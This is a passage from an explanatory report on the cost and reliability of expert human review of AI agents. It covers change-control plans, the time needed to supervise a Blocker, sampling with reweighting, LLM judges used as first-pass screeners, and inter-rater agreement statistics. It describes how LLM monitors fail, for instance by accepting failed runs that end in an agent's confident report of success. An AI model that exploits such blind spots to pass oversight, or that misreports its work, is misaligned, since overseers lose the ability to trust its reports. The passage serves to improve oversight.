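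*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (IMDRF, August 2026), from an international forum of device regulators, sets out similar principles for other countries but has no legal force itself. It calls for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and for a mechanism that stops the release of any change that fails them. Manufacturers will generally need authorisation to revise an authorised plan, including to relax a limit after a bad result, though some countries exempt minor changes.

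IMDRF also wants the tests to cover requirements "that are not part of the change but may be impacted", which is the reason for testing the robot at the kerb after correcting how it passes prams. The updated software must still meet the performance requirements of the version that the regulator authorised. This matters when updates are frequent. If each new version only had to be no more than 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, an agent that began with 1 per cent unsafe recommendations could pass the test at each of ten updates and still reach 3 per cent.

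The FDA is still working out how to treat devices based on generative AI, whose range of possible outputs is much harder to test. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper to gather views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Change control plans suit corrections the manufacturer can foresee, but expert reviewers are most useful when they find something nobody expected. Suppose physicians notice that the sepsis agent gives fluid too quickly to patients with heart failure, a hazard that none of its four rules covers. If the plan allows only retraining on new records, it doesn't cover adding a fifth rule, and the manufacturer will probably need a new submission even though the change makes the agent safer. The manufacturer could have included new hazard rules in the plan, but it would have had to specify how to test them before anyone had written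 them.

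## What review costs and how to choose the cases

A manufacturer that promises to test every update on 3,000 new held-out cases has to find and pay people to judge them.

### The time-cost formula

Saunders and colleagues worked out how long a person must watch an agent before the Blocker, the model that later takes over the blocking, has enough examples to learn from. The Blocker needs a certain number of attempted catastrophes, and the person has to sit through all the harmless play in between. The total time is

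$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the average time the person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and 120 such attempts were enough. That makes 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

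After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and only about one observation in 100,000 was still an attempted catastrophe. If the team had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 training examples at 0.8 seconds per observation would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days of continuous watching or 333 eight-hour working days.

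Finding each unsafe example took about two minutes of watching at the beginning and would have taken 22 hours later on. Halving the rate of unsafe behaviour doubles the time needed to find the next unsafe example, so every successful round of retraining makes the following round longer. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns quickly can therefore increase the human's workload. Reviewers who overlook some of the unsafe cases need even more time, a fifth more at the intensive care physicians' detection rate of 83 per cent.

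Some dangers also appear only late in training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take a person at least a year.

If a program can tell which runs failed, experts can review only those, and their workload shrinks as the agent improves. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained on simulated household tasks, where only the failed runs went to an annotator. The number of requests fell from about 116 to 14 per training step. The annotator was a language model, but the same share of work would have been saved with human experts. For most safety standards, though, no program can identify the runs that broke the rules, so experts also have to review runs that complied.

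### How long people take to read an agent's log

Several studies have recorded how long people need to check the work of language-model agents. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse et al., 2026), people looked for invented facts and skipped steps in the logs of agents that answered questions about industrial equipment. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), language models criticised the agents' steps, and people then judged whether the criticism was right. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026), people checked a program that breaks a research agent's work into single actions and claims and judges each one. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) examined whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones, such as editing a file or finding a price.

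| Study | Reviewers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues | Graduate students and researchers | 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory, 37 to 50 hours for 225 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Three data scientists with over ten years' experience | About 20 minutes per customer-service trajectory, 30 per data-analysis trajectory |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science | 25 to 50 hours for one pass through 20 trajectories |
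| Sun, Cheng and colleagues | Six graduate students and three senior researchers | About 800 hours for 1,128 trajectories |

The times differ mainly because the reviewers had different questions to answer. A general verdict on a whole run takes around ten minutes. Zhan and colleagues' annotators reviewed about 440 actions and claims per trajectory at 10 to 20 seconds each, or about 1.25 to 2.5 hours in total. *OSReward* used 800 hours of review, or 43 minutes per trajectory, but this includes three independent readings of each trajectory, a joint decision by senior researchers on the 282 where the readers disagreed, and another check of the hardest cases.

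*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the labelling effort behind several older collections. In TRAIL, a first annotator spent 35 minutes on each trace and four others spent 20 minutes each checking it, for a total of 115 minutes. In Who&When, three experts needed 84.3 hours for 184 traces, or about 27 minutes per trace.

These figures make failures look quick to find because the agents failed so often. Badave and colleagues' reviewers found hallucinations in 68 per cent of the trajectories, so at ten minutes per trajectory they spent about 15 minutes for each faulty one. If only one trajectory in 1,000 had been faulty, they would have spent about 167 hours for each. None of these reviewers judged conduct against a profession's safety rules, which may well take longer. An air traffic control instructor who watches a thirty-minute exercise in real time, for example, needs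 at least thirty minutes plus the time to write her report.

### The price of a round

Ma and colleagues assume a wage of 20 dollars an hour in their comparison, far less than physicians are paid. According to *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, physicians received 200 dollars an hour in the United States and 125 elsewhere for giving their own judgements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with false medical statements by language models, gives a rate of 130 dollars for general practitioners and a suggested 30 for fact-checkers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires specialists to grade AI systems, advertises an average of 86 dollars across all fields.

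Suppose one physician judges each of a sepsis agent's cases, spending ten minutes on each and earning 130 dollars an hour. The number of cases needed depends on what the manufacturer wants to show.

| Purpose | Cases | Hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, if the physicians find no failure | 300 | 50 | 6,500 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, if they find no failure | 3,000 | 500 | 65,000 |
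| Detect a fall from 2% to 1% between two versions | 4,600 | 767 | 99,700 |
| Failure rate below 0.01%, if they find no failure | 30,000 | 5,000 | 650,000 |

At the rate *Sense and Sensitivity* gives for American physicians, every total would be about 50% higher. Recruitment, training and second opinions would cost extra. A company that sells medical devices could still afford most of these rounds, though perhaps not after every small update.

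The manufacturer may have more trouble finding the hours. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and validating criteria for clinical AI, or about 184 hours a month for the whole group. At that pace, 500 hours of work would take nearly three months. 5,000 hours would take more than two years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the agent by then.

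### Ways of choosing cases

Suppose the delivery robots have made 10,000 trips and the pavement inspectors have time to watch 400. If the inspectors pick trips at random, most of the trips they watch will be uneventful, but they can estimate how often the robots are unsafe, and they may find a fault that nobody thought to look for.

Reviewers will find more unsafe trips if they have a signal that predicts which trips are unsafe. Badave and colleagues tested simple yes-or-no ratings of each run, such as whether the agent had justified its answer clearly. Hallucinations appeared in 9 per cent of runs with a clear justification and 94 per cent of runs without one. A developer with a signal this strong could send the runs without a clear justification straight to reviewers, but this result comes from one set of 213 industrial runs and the signal may be weaker elsewhere.

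A bad outcome is a less reliable guide to which cases need review. Ma and colleagues had teams of agents solve puzzles whose correct steps a program could check. Depending on the model, 8 to 30 per cent of the failed steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. Reviewers who looked only at unsolved puzzles would have missed those steps.

Another way is to have several models judge every run and have people review the runs on which the models disagree. *OSReward* provides some evidence for this, since all the models in its pool were wrong together in only 1 per cent of cases. However, a large pool may disagree about a great many runs, and a small panel of the strongest models can be unanimous and wrong because they tend to make mistakes on the same runs. For a separate set of training data, Sun, Cheng and colleagues kept only the runs on which almost all the strong judges agreed,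 about 85 per cent of the total. A developer with a similar filter could give the other 15 per cent to people.

Developers can also try to make the agent fail. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, which lowers ρ and therefore the human's workload. Zhan and colleagues built a set of 100 test questions, 75 of which were those that made two trial agents hallucinate most, out of 322 candidates. They made the other 25 by changing a detail in a solvable question, such as a date, so that it had no true answer. Checking by hand that a question had no answer took about 30 minutes. A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail, but the circumstances that cause it may hardly ever arise in service.

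Saunders and colleagues also consider calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, which resembles the novelty sampling in RLSF. They warn that the program that decides when to call her must never miss a new kind of danger. This is a demanding requirement, because a program that could recognise every new danger could already do most of her work.

### Correcting for the choice

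Inspectors who choose mostly risky trips can't treat the failure rate among those trips as the robots' overall failure rate. Suppose a program marks 500 of the 10,000 trips as risky, for example because the robot braked hard. One in five of these is unsafe, compared with one in a hundred of the other 9,500. That makes 100 + 95 = 195 unsafe trips, an overall failure rate of 1.95 per cent.

The inspectors, who don't know this, watch 300 of the risky trips and 100 of the others. They find about 60 unsafe trips among the risky ones and one among the rest. Their raw unsafe rate is about 61 out of 400, or 15 per cent, which is nearly eight times the true rate.

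To correct it, they count each trip according to how many it represents. A risky trip they watched stands for 500/300, or 1.67 trips, and each of the others stands for 95:

$$\frac{60 \times \frac{500}{300} + 1 \times \frac{9500}{100}}{10000} = \frac{100 + 95}{10000} = 1.95\%$$

The estimate is right on average, but nearly half of it depends on a single unsafe trip. The inspectors would have reported 1 per cent if they had found no unsafe trips among the 100 ordinary ones, and 2.9 per cent if they had found two. The table compares four ways of allocating 400 reviews. The last column gives the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically differs from 1.95 per cent by chance.

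| Trips the inspectors watch | Unsafe trips they can expect to find | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 8 | 0.69 points |
| 70 risky, 330 others | 17 | 0.57 points |
| 300 risky, 100 others | 61 | 0.95 points |
| 400 risky | 80 | No estimate possible |

If the inspectors watch only risky trips, reweighting cannot correct the estimated failure rate, because they saw none of the other 9,500 trips. A developer who needs unsafe examples for training will still prefer the risky trips. For an assessment, the mixture of 70 and 330 is the best of the four, since it finds twice as many unsafe trips as a random sample and estimates the failure rate more precisely. The inspectors have to record how they chose each trip, or nobody can work out the weights afterwards.

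This also affects how to read published results. Zhan and colleagues describe their 100 questions as a stress test, so the hallucination rates on them can't be used to estimate how often the same agents hallucinate in ordinary use.

### Letting a model read first

The cheapest way to save the experts' time is to have a language model read every run and pass only the suspicious ones to them. The time saved depends largely on how often the model raises false alarms.

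Badave and colleagues' model agreed with the human reviewers on 176 of 224 trajectories, or 79 per cent. This is only a modest improvement on a program that flagged everything, which would have agreed on 68 per cent. The model flagged 141 of the 153 faulty trajectories, along with 36 of the 71 good ones. The paper describes the human review as blind, but the reviewers' documents contained the model's verdict, which they were told to ignore at first. The true agreement may therefore be somewhat lower than 79 per cent.

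*OSReward* tests 27 models as judges. The most accurate was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the company has since replaced with newer models. It judged 89.7 per cent of all runs correctly. On a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones that human annotators had disagreed about, it judged 69.7 per cent correctly, the same score it would have got by marking every run as a failure.

The next table applies these detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 runs, of which 200 are faulty. The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same when faults are rare, which may not be true.

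| Source of the rates | Faulty runs the model flags | Good runs it flags | Runs left for people | Faulty runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues | 92.2% | 50.7% | 5,153 | 16 |
| *OSReward*, all runs | 88.9% | 8.9% | 1,050 | 22 |
| *OSReward*, hard runs | 69.7% | 30.2% | 3,099 | 61 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 100 dollars for the full set of 1,019 runs, or ten cents each. Ten minutes of a physician's time at 130 dollars an hour costs about 22 dollars, so having physicians read all 10,000 runs would cost about 217,000 dollars. With the model reading first, the total falls to roughly 24,000 dollars at the rates in the middle row.

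Ten cents a verdict is still expensive when a training run needs millions of them. Sun, Cheng and colleagues therefore trained two smaller judges that cost between a thirtieth and a sixtieth as much as the leading models. The larger one was correct on 85.6 per cent of the full set.

The missed faults follow a pattern. The judges in *OSReward* accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and in the failed runs they accepted, the agent had usually stopped before finishing the task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7 per cent of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed 5 to 7 per cent. Running the same judge again, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6 to 9 per cent. A run that ends with a confident report of success is therefore likely to be accepted.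 Combining the best three judges by majority vote improved results by only about one percentage point.

Badave and colleagues' model was weak on faults that a reader can spot only by comparing distant parts of the log. It recognised 3 of 17 cases in which the agent referred to something that never existed or happened, and 4 of 21 in which a conclusion did not follow from its premises. It did better when the agent had skipped or invented a required step, recognising 78 of 95 cases. Developers could use such a model for the kinds of fault it recognises well and leave the others to people.

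A judge can also flag a real error but explain it wrongly. Pisupati and colleagues report that about 88 per cent of their strongest judge's flags picked out a real error, and about 65 per cent also explained it correctly. (The published counts give lower figures, with no judge above 87 per cent overall on the first measure or 60 per cent on the second.) A wrong explanation does little harm if a person reads the run anyway, but a developer who turns it into a new penalty may try to correct a fault the agent doesn't have.

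A more cautious approach is to have the model assist with every case. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels, with evidence, for the failed runs of programming agents. Two people then read each run in full and decided every label. This saves writing time but hardly any reading time. The two people agreed closely, but this may be partly because they started from the same draft.

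People can also improve the model's instructions. In Zhan and colleagues' study, annotators compared their judgements with the program's, and the team revised the prompts after each of three rounds. The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71 to 46 and then to 4 per cent. However, the annotators seem to have used the same 20 trajectories in every round, so the share would probably be higher on new ones.

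### Estimating what the model missed

Reviewers who read only flagged trajectories can't learn how many faulty ones the model has passed. Pisupati and colleagues reviewed only flagged trajectories to save time, and they acknowledge that their data show how often a flag is right but not how many errors the judges overlook. Badave and colleagues' reviewers read every trajectory and found faults in 12 of the 47 that the model had passed.

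Reviewers can estimate how many unsafe runs a model misses by reading a random sample of the runs it passes. Suppose the model screens 10,000 runs, flags 1,000 and passes 9,000. Reviewers read all the flagged runs and find 150 unsafe ones. They also read 300 of the passed runs, chosen at random, and find 3 unsafe ones. If the same 1 per cent rate holds for all the passed runs, about 90 of them are unsafe. On that estimate, the model caught 150 of 240 unsafe runs, or 63 per cent. At ten minutes a run, reading these 1,300 runs takes 217 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

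Three unsafe runs in a sample of 300 give only a rough estimate of how many the model missed. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, so the model may have missed as few as 19 unsafe runs or as many as 260 among the 9,000. Even if the sample had contained no unsafe runs, the rule from the retraining tests would put the rate at up to 1 per cent, or 90 unsafe runs.

Reviewers should receive flagged and passed runs mixed together, without the model's verdict, since someone who knows a run has already passed may read it less carefully. They also need a new sample after each retraining. In Road Runner, for example, a sample from the early frames would not have revealed the Blocker's blind spot.

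## How far expert reviewers agree

Paying one physician to judge each case makes sense only if another physician would usually give the same verdict. Several statistics measure how far independent reviewers agree, and they can suggest very different levels of agreement for the same verdicts.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, depends heavily on how close two verdicts must be to count as the same. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, two clinicians gave scores from 1 to 6. Their scores were identical 48.7 per cent of the time and within one point of each other 88.8 per cent of the time. For the safety of the advice, the figures were 37.5 and 87.5 per cent.

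Reviewers also agree by chance, and when unsafe cases are rare, they do so nearly all the time. Suppose two pavement inspectors independently judge the same 1,000 robot trips.

| | Second inspector: safe | Second inspector: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector: safe | 945 | 25 |
| First inspector: unsafe | 25 | 5 |

They agree on 950 trips, or 95 per cent. But each called only 3 per cent of the trips unsafe, so they would have agreed on about 94 per cent even if they had picked those trips at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

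$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the example p_e is 0.97² + 0.03², or 0.9418, so kappa is 0.0082/0.0582 = 0.14. A developer collecting the unsafe trips for training would also see little agreement, because at least one inspector flagged 55 of them and both flagged only five. If the inspectors had each called half the trips unsafe, 95 per cent agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.90.

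In *Beyond Majority Vote*, pairs of medical experts checked 114 passages from chatbot answers for factual errors, mostly passages on which earlier judges had disagreed. The experts agreed on 81 per cent, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of reviewers, was only 0.05. Alpha was low because most verdicts were "error", which made agreement by chance likely. Both experts found an error in 90 passages, they disagreed on 22, and neither found an error in the remaining 2.

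The choice of reviewers affects measured agreement as much as the choice of statistic does. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and the paper's author labelled the same 50 answers. Kappa was 0.88 between the author and one clinician, but 0.47 between the two clinicians. The first figure alone would make the labels seem much more reliable than they are.

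### The intraclass correlation

For grades on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It divides the variation in the grades into three parts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Reviewers' ratings vary because the cases really differ, because some reviewers are stricter than others, and because of noise, which covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one reviewer's dislike of a particular manoeuvre. With an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.2, a fifth of the variation comes from real differences between the cases, and the developer can use that part to learn about the agent.

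This version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as error, so reviewers who rank cases in a similar order can still get a modest score. For example, *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.92 between pairs of raters, but an ICC of 0.57 for a single rater's overall score. A developer who only compares two attempts at the same task can tolerate differences in strictness, as long as one reviewer grades both. But if every grade below 3 triggers a penalty, a strict reviewer may penalize an attempt that a more lenient one would not.

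The ICC also falls when the cases are all much alike, because there is little real difference to detect. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six clinicians rated answers that a chatbot and other clinicians had written to diabetes patients. The ICC for one clinician's rating of overall quality was 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers. The answers may have been about equally good, though the raters may also have been careless. If an agent improves until most of its decisions are acceptable, its reviewers' ICC will likewise fall, even if they work as carefully as before.

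### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much psychiatrists agree about AI answers to people with mental health problems. They wrote messages from imaginary users, covering dangers such as suicide, delusions and continued drug use, and collected 90 answers from each of four language models. Three certified psychiatrists then graded all 360 answers on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

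Each factor had a five-point scale with a written description of every level, and 5 was always the best grade. Before they started, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, grading practice answers and discussing where they differed. The table shows six of the eight factors.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Mean grade, A | Mean grade, B | Mean grade, C |
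|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues count reliability below 0.40 as poor, and a single psychiatrist's grades fell below that on every factor. The two harm factors, which matter most for safety, were among the three least reliable. This may be partly because the psychiatrists considered most of the answers nearly harmless, so their harm grades varied little from one answer to another.

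Seven of the ten answers with the greatest disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues write that the psychiatrists disagreed more about these subjects than any other, though in their own figures disagreement was slightly greater for answers about hallucinations. The psychiatrists' grades differed from their joint average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder, where they agreed most. That difference is statistically significant but not large.

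Across all factors, psychiatrist A graded higher than psychiatrist C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in 15 per cent. On boundaries, which covers the clarity of the model's stated limits and referrals to professionals, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make the person close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model can't know. On boundaries, C gave high marks only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not be presented as therapy.

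Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that more calibration would not reconcile them. This is plausible for A and B, but the boundaries factor is a weaker example than they suggest. Level 4 requires an answer to state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care. Level 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither level, so each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the description counted. Asking about the two requirements separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

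The paper also seems wrong to interpret C's high grades on its harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger than the other reviewers. A 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers safe but inadequate.

The study used three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and only one represented each philosophy. None of them graded the same answer twice, so the study can't show whether psychiatrist C would give the same grades a month later. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for other panels to repeat the study.

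### A form that asks about behaviour

Another group of clinicians agreed much more closely on a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians graded each conversation on five aspects of safety, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

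The clinicians' form had 30 items, mostly about things a reader can find in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The worst failing in a conversation determined its grade. The clinicians also had large differences to detect, since about 31 per cent of the grades were "best practice" and 24 per cent were "high potential for harm".

The result is some evidence that experts can agree about safety in mental health, but the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. They still disagreed on a quarter of the grades, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

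### Reviewing medical records

Physicians in hospitals have reviewed each other's work for decades, and their level of agreement seems closer to the psychiatrists' than to Spring Health's. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis with an average kappa of 0.31 and a later review with values from 0.32 to 0.70.

In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) asked whether reviewers agree more where medical evidence is stronger. Twelve reviewers did 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from American veterans' clinics, grading a year of care from 1 to 6. The evidence on treatment was well developed for diabetes and high blood pressure, but weaker for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) and a group of acute conditions. The paper reports how much of the variance in grades came from each source.

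| Condition | Real differences between patients | Reviewers' strictness | Noise | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Diabetes | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| COPD | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Acute conditions | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.16 |

The ICC was higher for diabetes than for COPD because reviewers could tell good diabetes care from bad, whereas most COPD care looked much the same to them. Noise was also greater for diabetes, so reviewers were not generally more careful or more uniform where the evidence was firm. If this carries over to AI agents, reviewers will agree best about decisions that a clear standard covers, where developers could often have written a cost function anyway.

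### Outcomes and conduct

Reviewers agree more about what happened to a patient than about how well the staff acted. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) reports a study in which geriatricians and specialist nurses reviewed the records of 313 frail older people. Five outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but no measure of the process of care did.

The same pattern appears with agents that operate a web browser. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators judged the agents' process and outcome on 103 tasks. An agent that did everything right but met a login page it had no password for would pass on process and fail on outcome. The annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the process 72.8 per cent of the time (kappa 0.45).

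(They then saw the verdict of an AI verifier and could change their minds. Raw agreement on the outcome rose to 82.5 per cent, but kappa fell to 0.53. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, and as failure became the more usual verdict, agreement by chance became more likely.)

This is unfortunate for safety review, because many standards concern conduct. A reviewer who judged only outcomes would have passed BAW123's direct climb.

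### How many reviewers a verdict needs

Averaging several reviewers' grades cancels some of their individual errors. If a single review has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the psychiatrists' results well. Over all factors together, one psychiatrist's ratings had an ICC of 0.269, so the average of three should have an ICC of 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, which is the figure Jafari and colleagues report. The formula can also estimate the ICC for one reviewer from the ICC for an average. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), the average of four physicians' grades had an ICC of 0.416 for the harm that AI health summaries might do. This implies an ICC of about 0.15 for one physician, close to the psychiatrists' figures for harm.

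Solving for k gives the number of reviewers needed to reach a target R:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, reaching 0.8 takes 16 reviewers (0.64/0.04). Reaching the same target in Hofer and colleagues' study would take five reviewers for diabetes and 21 for acute conditions, and grading boundaries would take 42 psychiatrists. If a physician spends ten minutes on each case and costs 130 dollars an hour, having 16 physicians judge each of 300 cases would take 800 hours and cost 104,000 dollars, compared with 6,500 dollars for one physician.

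A developer needs this many only if each case's grade has to be reliable, for example because it will become a training label. To measure an agent's average performance, it is better to spread the reviews over more cases. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of 20 English hospitals, found that single reviews had low reliability but averages over 50 patients' records were much more reliable. The developer should then assign cases to reviewers at random. If psychiatrist C had graded most of one model's answers, that model would have looked worse than it was.

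The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose real differences between cases make up 20 per cent of the variance in grades, misjudgements that all reviewers share make up 10 per cent, and individual errors make up the other 70. Two reviewers' grades then correlate at 0.3, because shared misjudgements count as agreement. With 16 reviewers, the formula would give a reliability of 0.87, but only 58 per cent of the variance in their average grade would reflect real differences. Adding more reviewers could not raise that share above 67 per cent.

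### What disagreement does in training

Random errors in experts' verdicts blur the boundary between safe and unsafe that a model learns from them. Suppose all the pavement inspectors consider it unsafe for the robot to pass within a metre of somebody, but they misjudge distances by up to 30 centimetres either way. They will then call some passes at 1.1 metres unsafe and some at 0.9 metres safe. The model's estimate changes gradually between 0.7 and 1.3 metres instead of jumping at 1 metre. The midpoint is still right, so more verdicts will help the model find it. Developers can also correct obvious mistakes, as Saunders and colleagues did in 20 minutes for Road Runner.

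Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if the inspectors follow different rules. Suppose one inspector calls a robot's pass unsafe whenever it is within a metre, and the other whenever it is faster than walking pace. A model that penalises the robot only when more than half of the verdicts are "unsafe" would penalise only passes that are both close and fast. Neither inspector uses that rule, and each would consider some of the passes it allows unsafe.

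Averaged grades have the same problem. When A gave an answer 4 for boundaries and C gave it 2, the average was 3. On the written scale, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist had judged it that way.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) shows how such differences carry over to trained models. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow graded the same 60 patient snapshots from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), and the researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. When the models were applied to 2,600 cases from another source, the average kappa between them was only 0.255. The output of a hospital's system could therefore depend a good deal on which consultant labelled its training data.

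### Majority vote

A majority vote takes little effort and is easy to explain. The table shows how different voting rules would change the results from Festor and colleagues' simulated ward if three physicians judged each dose and their errors were independent.

| A dose is stopped if | Dangerous doses stopped | Safe doses stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One physician, judging alone, objects | 83% | 29% |
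| At least two of three object | 92% | 20% |
| Any of three objects | 99.5% | 64% |
| All three object | 57% | 2% |

The majority does better than one physician on both counts, but only for dangers that each reviewer catches more than half the time. If each reviewer catches a danger 40 per cent of the time, the majority catches it only 35 per cent of the time. For rare and subtle hazards, developers may prefer to investigate an objection even if only one reviewer raises it.

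Sylolypavan and colleagues found that a model trained on a vote among all 11 consultants performed poorly, scoring 0.254 at recognising patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there. The score rose to 0.438 when the vote included only consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well. The researchers recommend checking this "learnability" before looking for a consensus.

Their test is too weak to support that advice. The score is the share of correct answers, and half the patients survived, so a program that graded every patient A would have scored 0.50. The selected consultants may just have used the extreme grades more often. Grades that are easy to reproduce also aren't necessarily good, since a model could match most of C's grades for boundaries by always answering 2.

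### Adjudication

In adjudication, reviewers discuss the cases on which they disagree, or another expert decides. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individually, the specialists had found between 74 and 82 per cent of the cases that were moderate or worse by that consensus. Their majority vote had found 88.1 per cent, and the other 11.9 per cent were identified only through discussion.

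The comparison favours discussion because the consensus counts as the truth. Still, discussion could settle many of the disagreements. One specialist could point out that an apparent lesion was dust on the lens, and together the specialists worked out more exact definitions of the grades. The team trained the model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used the adjudicated ones only for tuning and testing.

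Discussion is a less convincing way to reach agreement when reviewers have no specific evidence to point to. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients, first alone and then after talking in pairs. Reliability for the overall quality of care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs. Each pair had reached an understanding that other pairs largely did not share. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the medical experts were adjudicators, and they agreed little more than chance would predict.

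Developers can test for this by giving some of the disputed cases to a separate panel. If both panels reach the same verdicts, the discussion probably uncovered something about the cases.

### Modelling each reviewer

Majority voting gives every reviewer the same weight, which *Learn2Agree* (2021) describes as particularly harmful when reviewers differ in expertise. The Dawid-Skene model, one of the methods listed in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), estimates how reliable each reviewer is. It starts with a rough guess at the true verdicts, calculates how often each reviewer disagrees with them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

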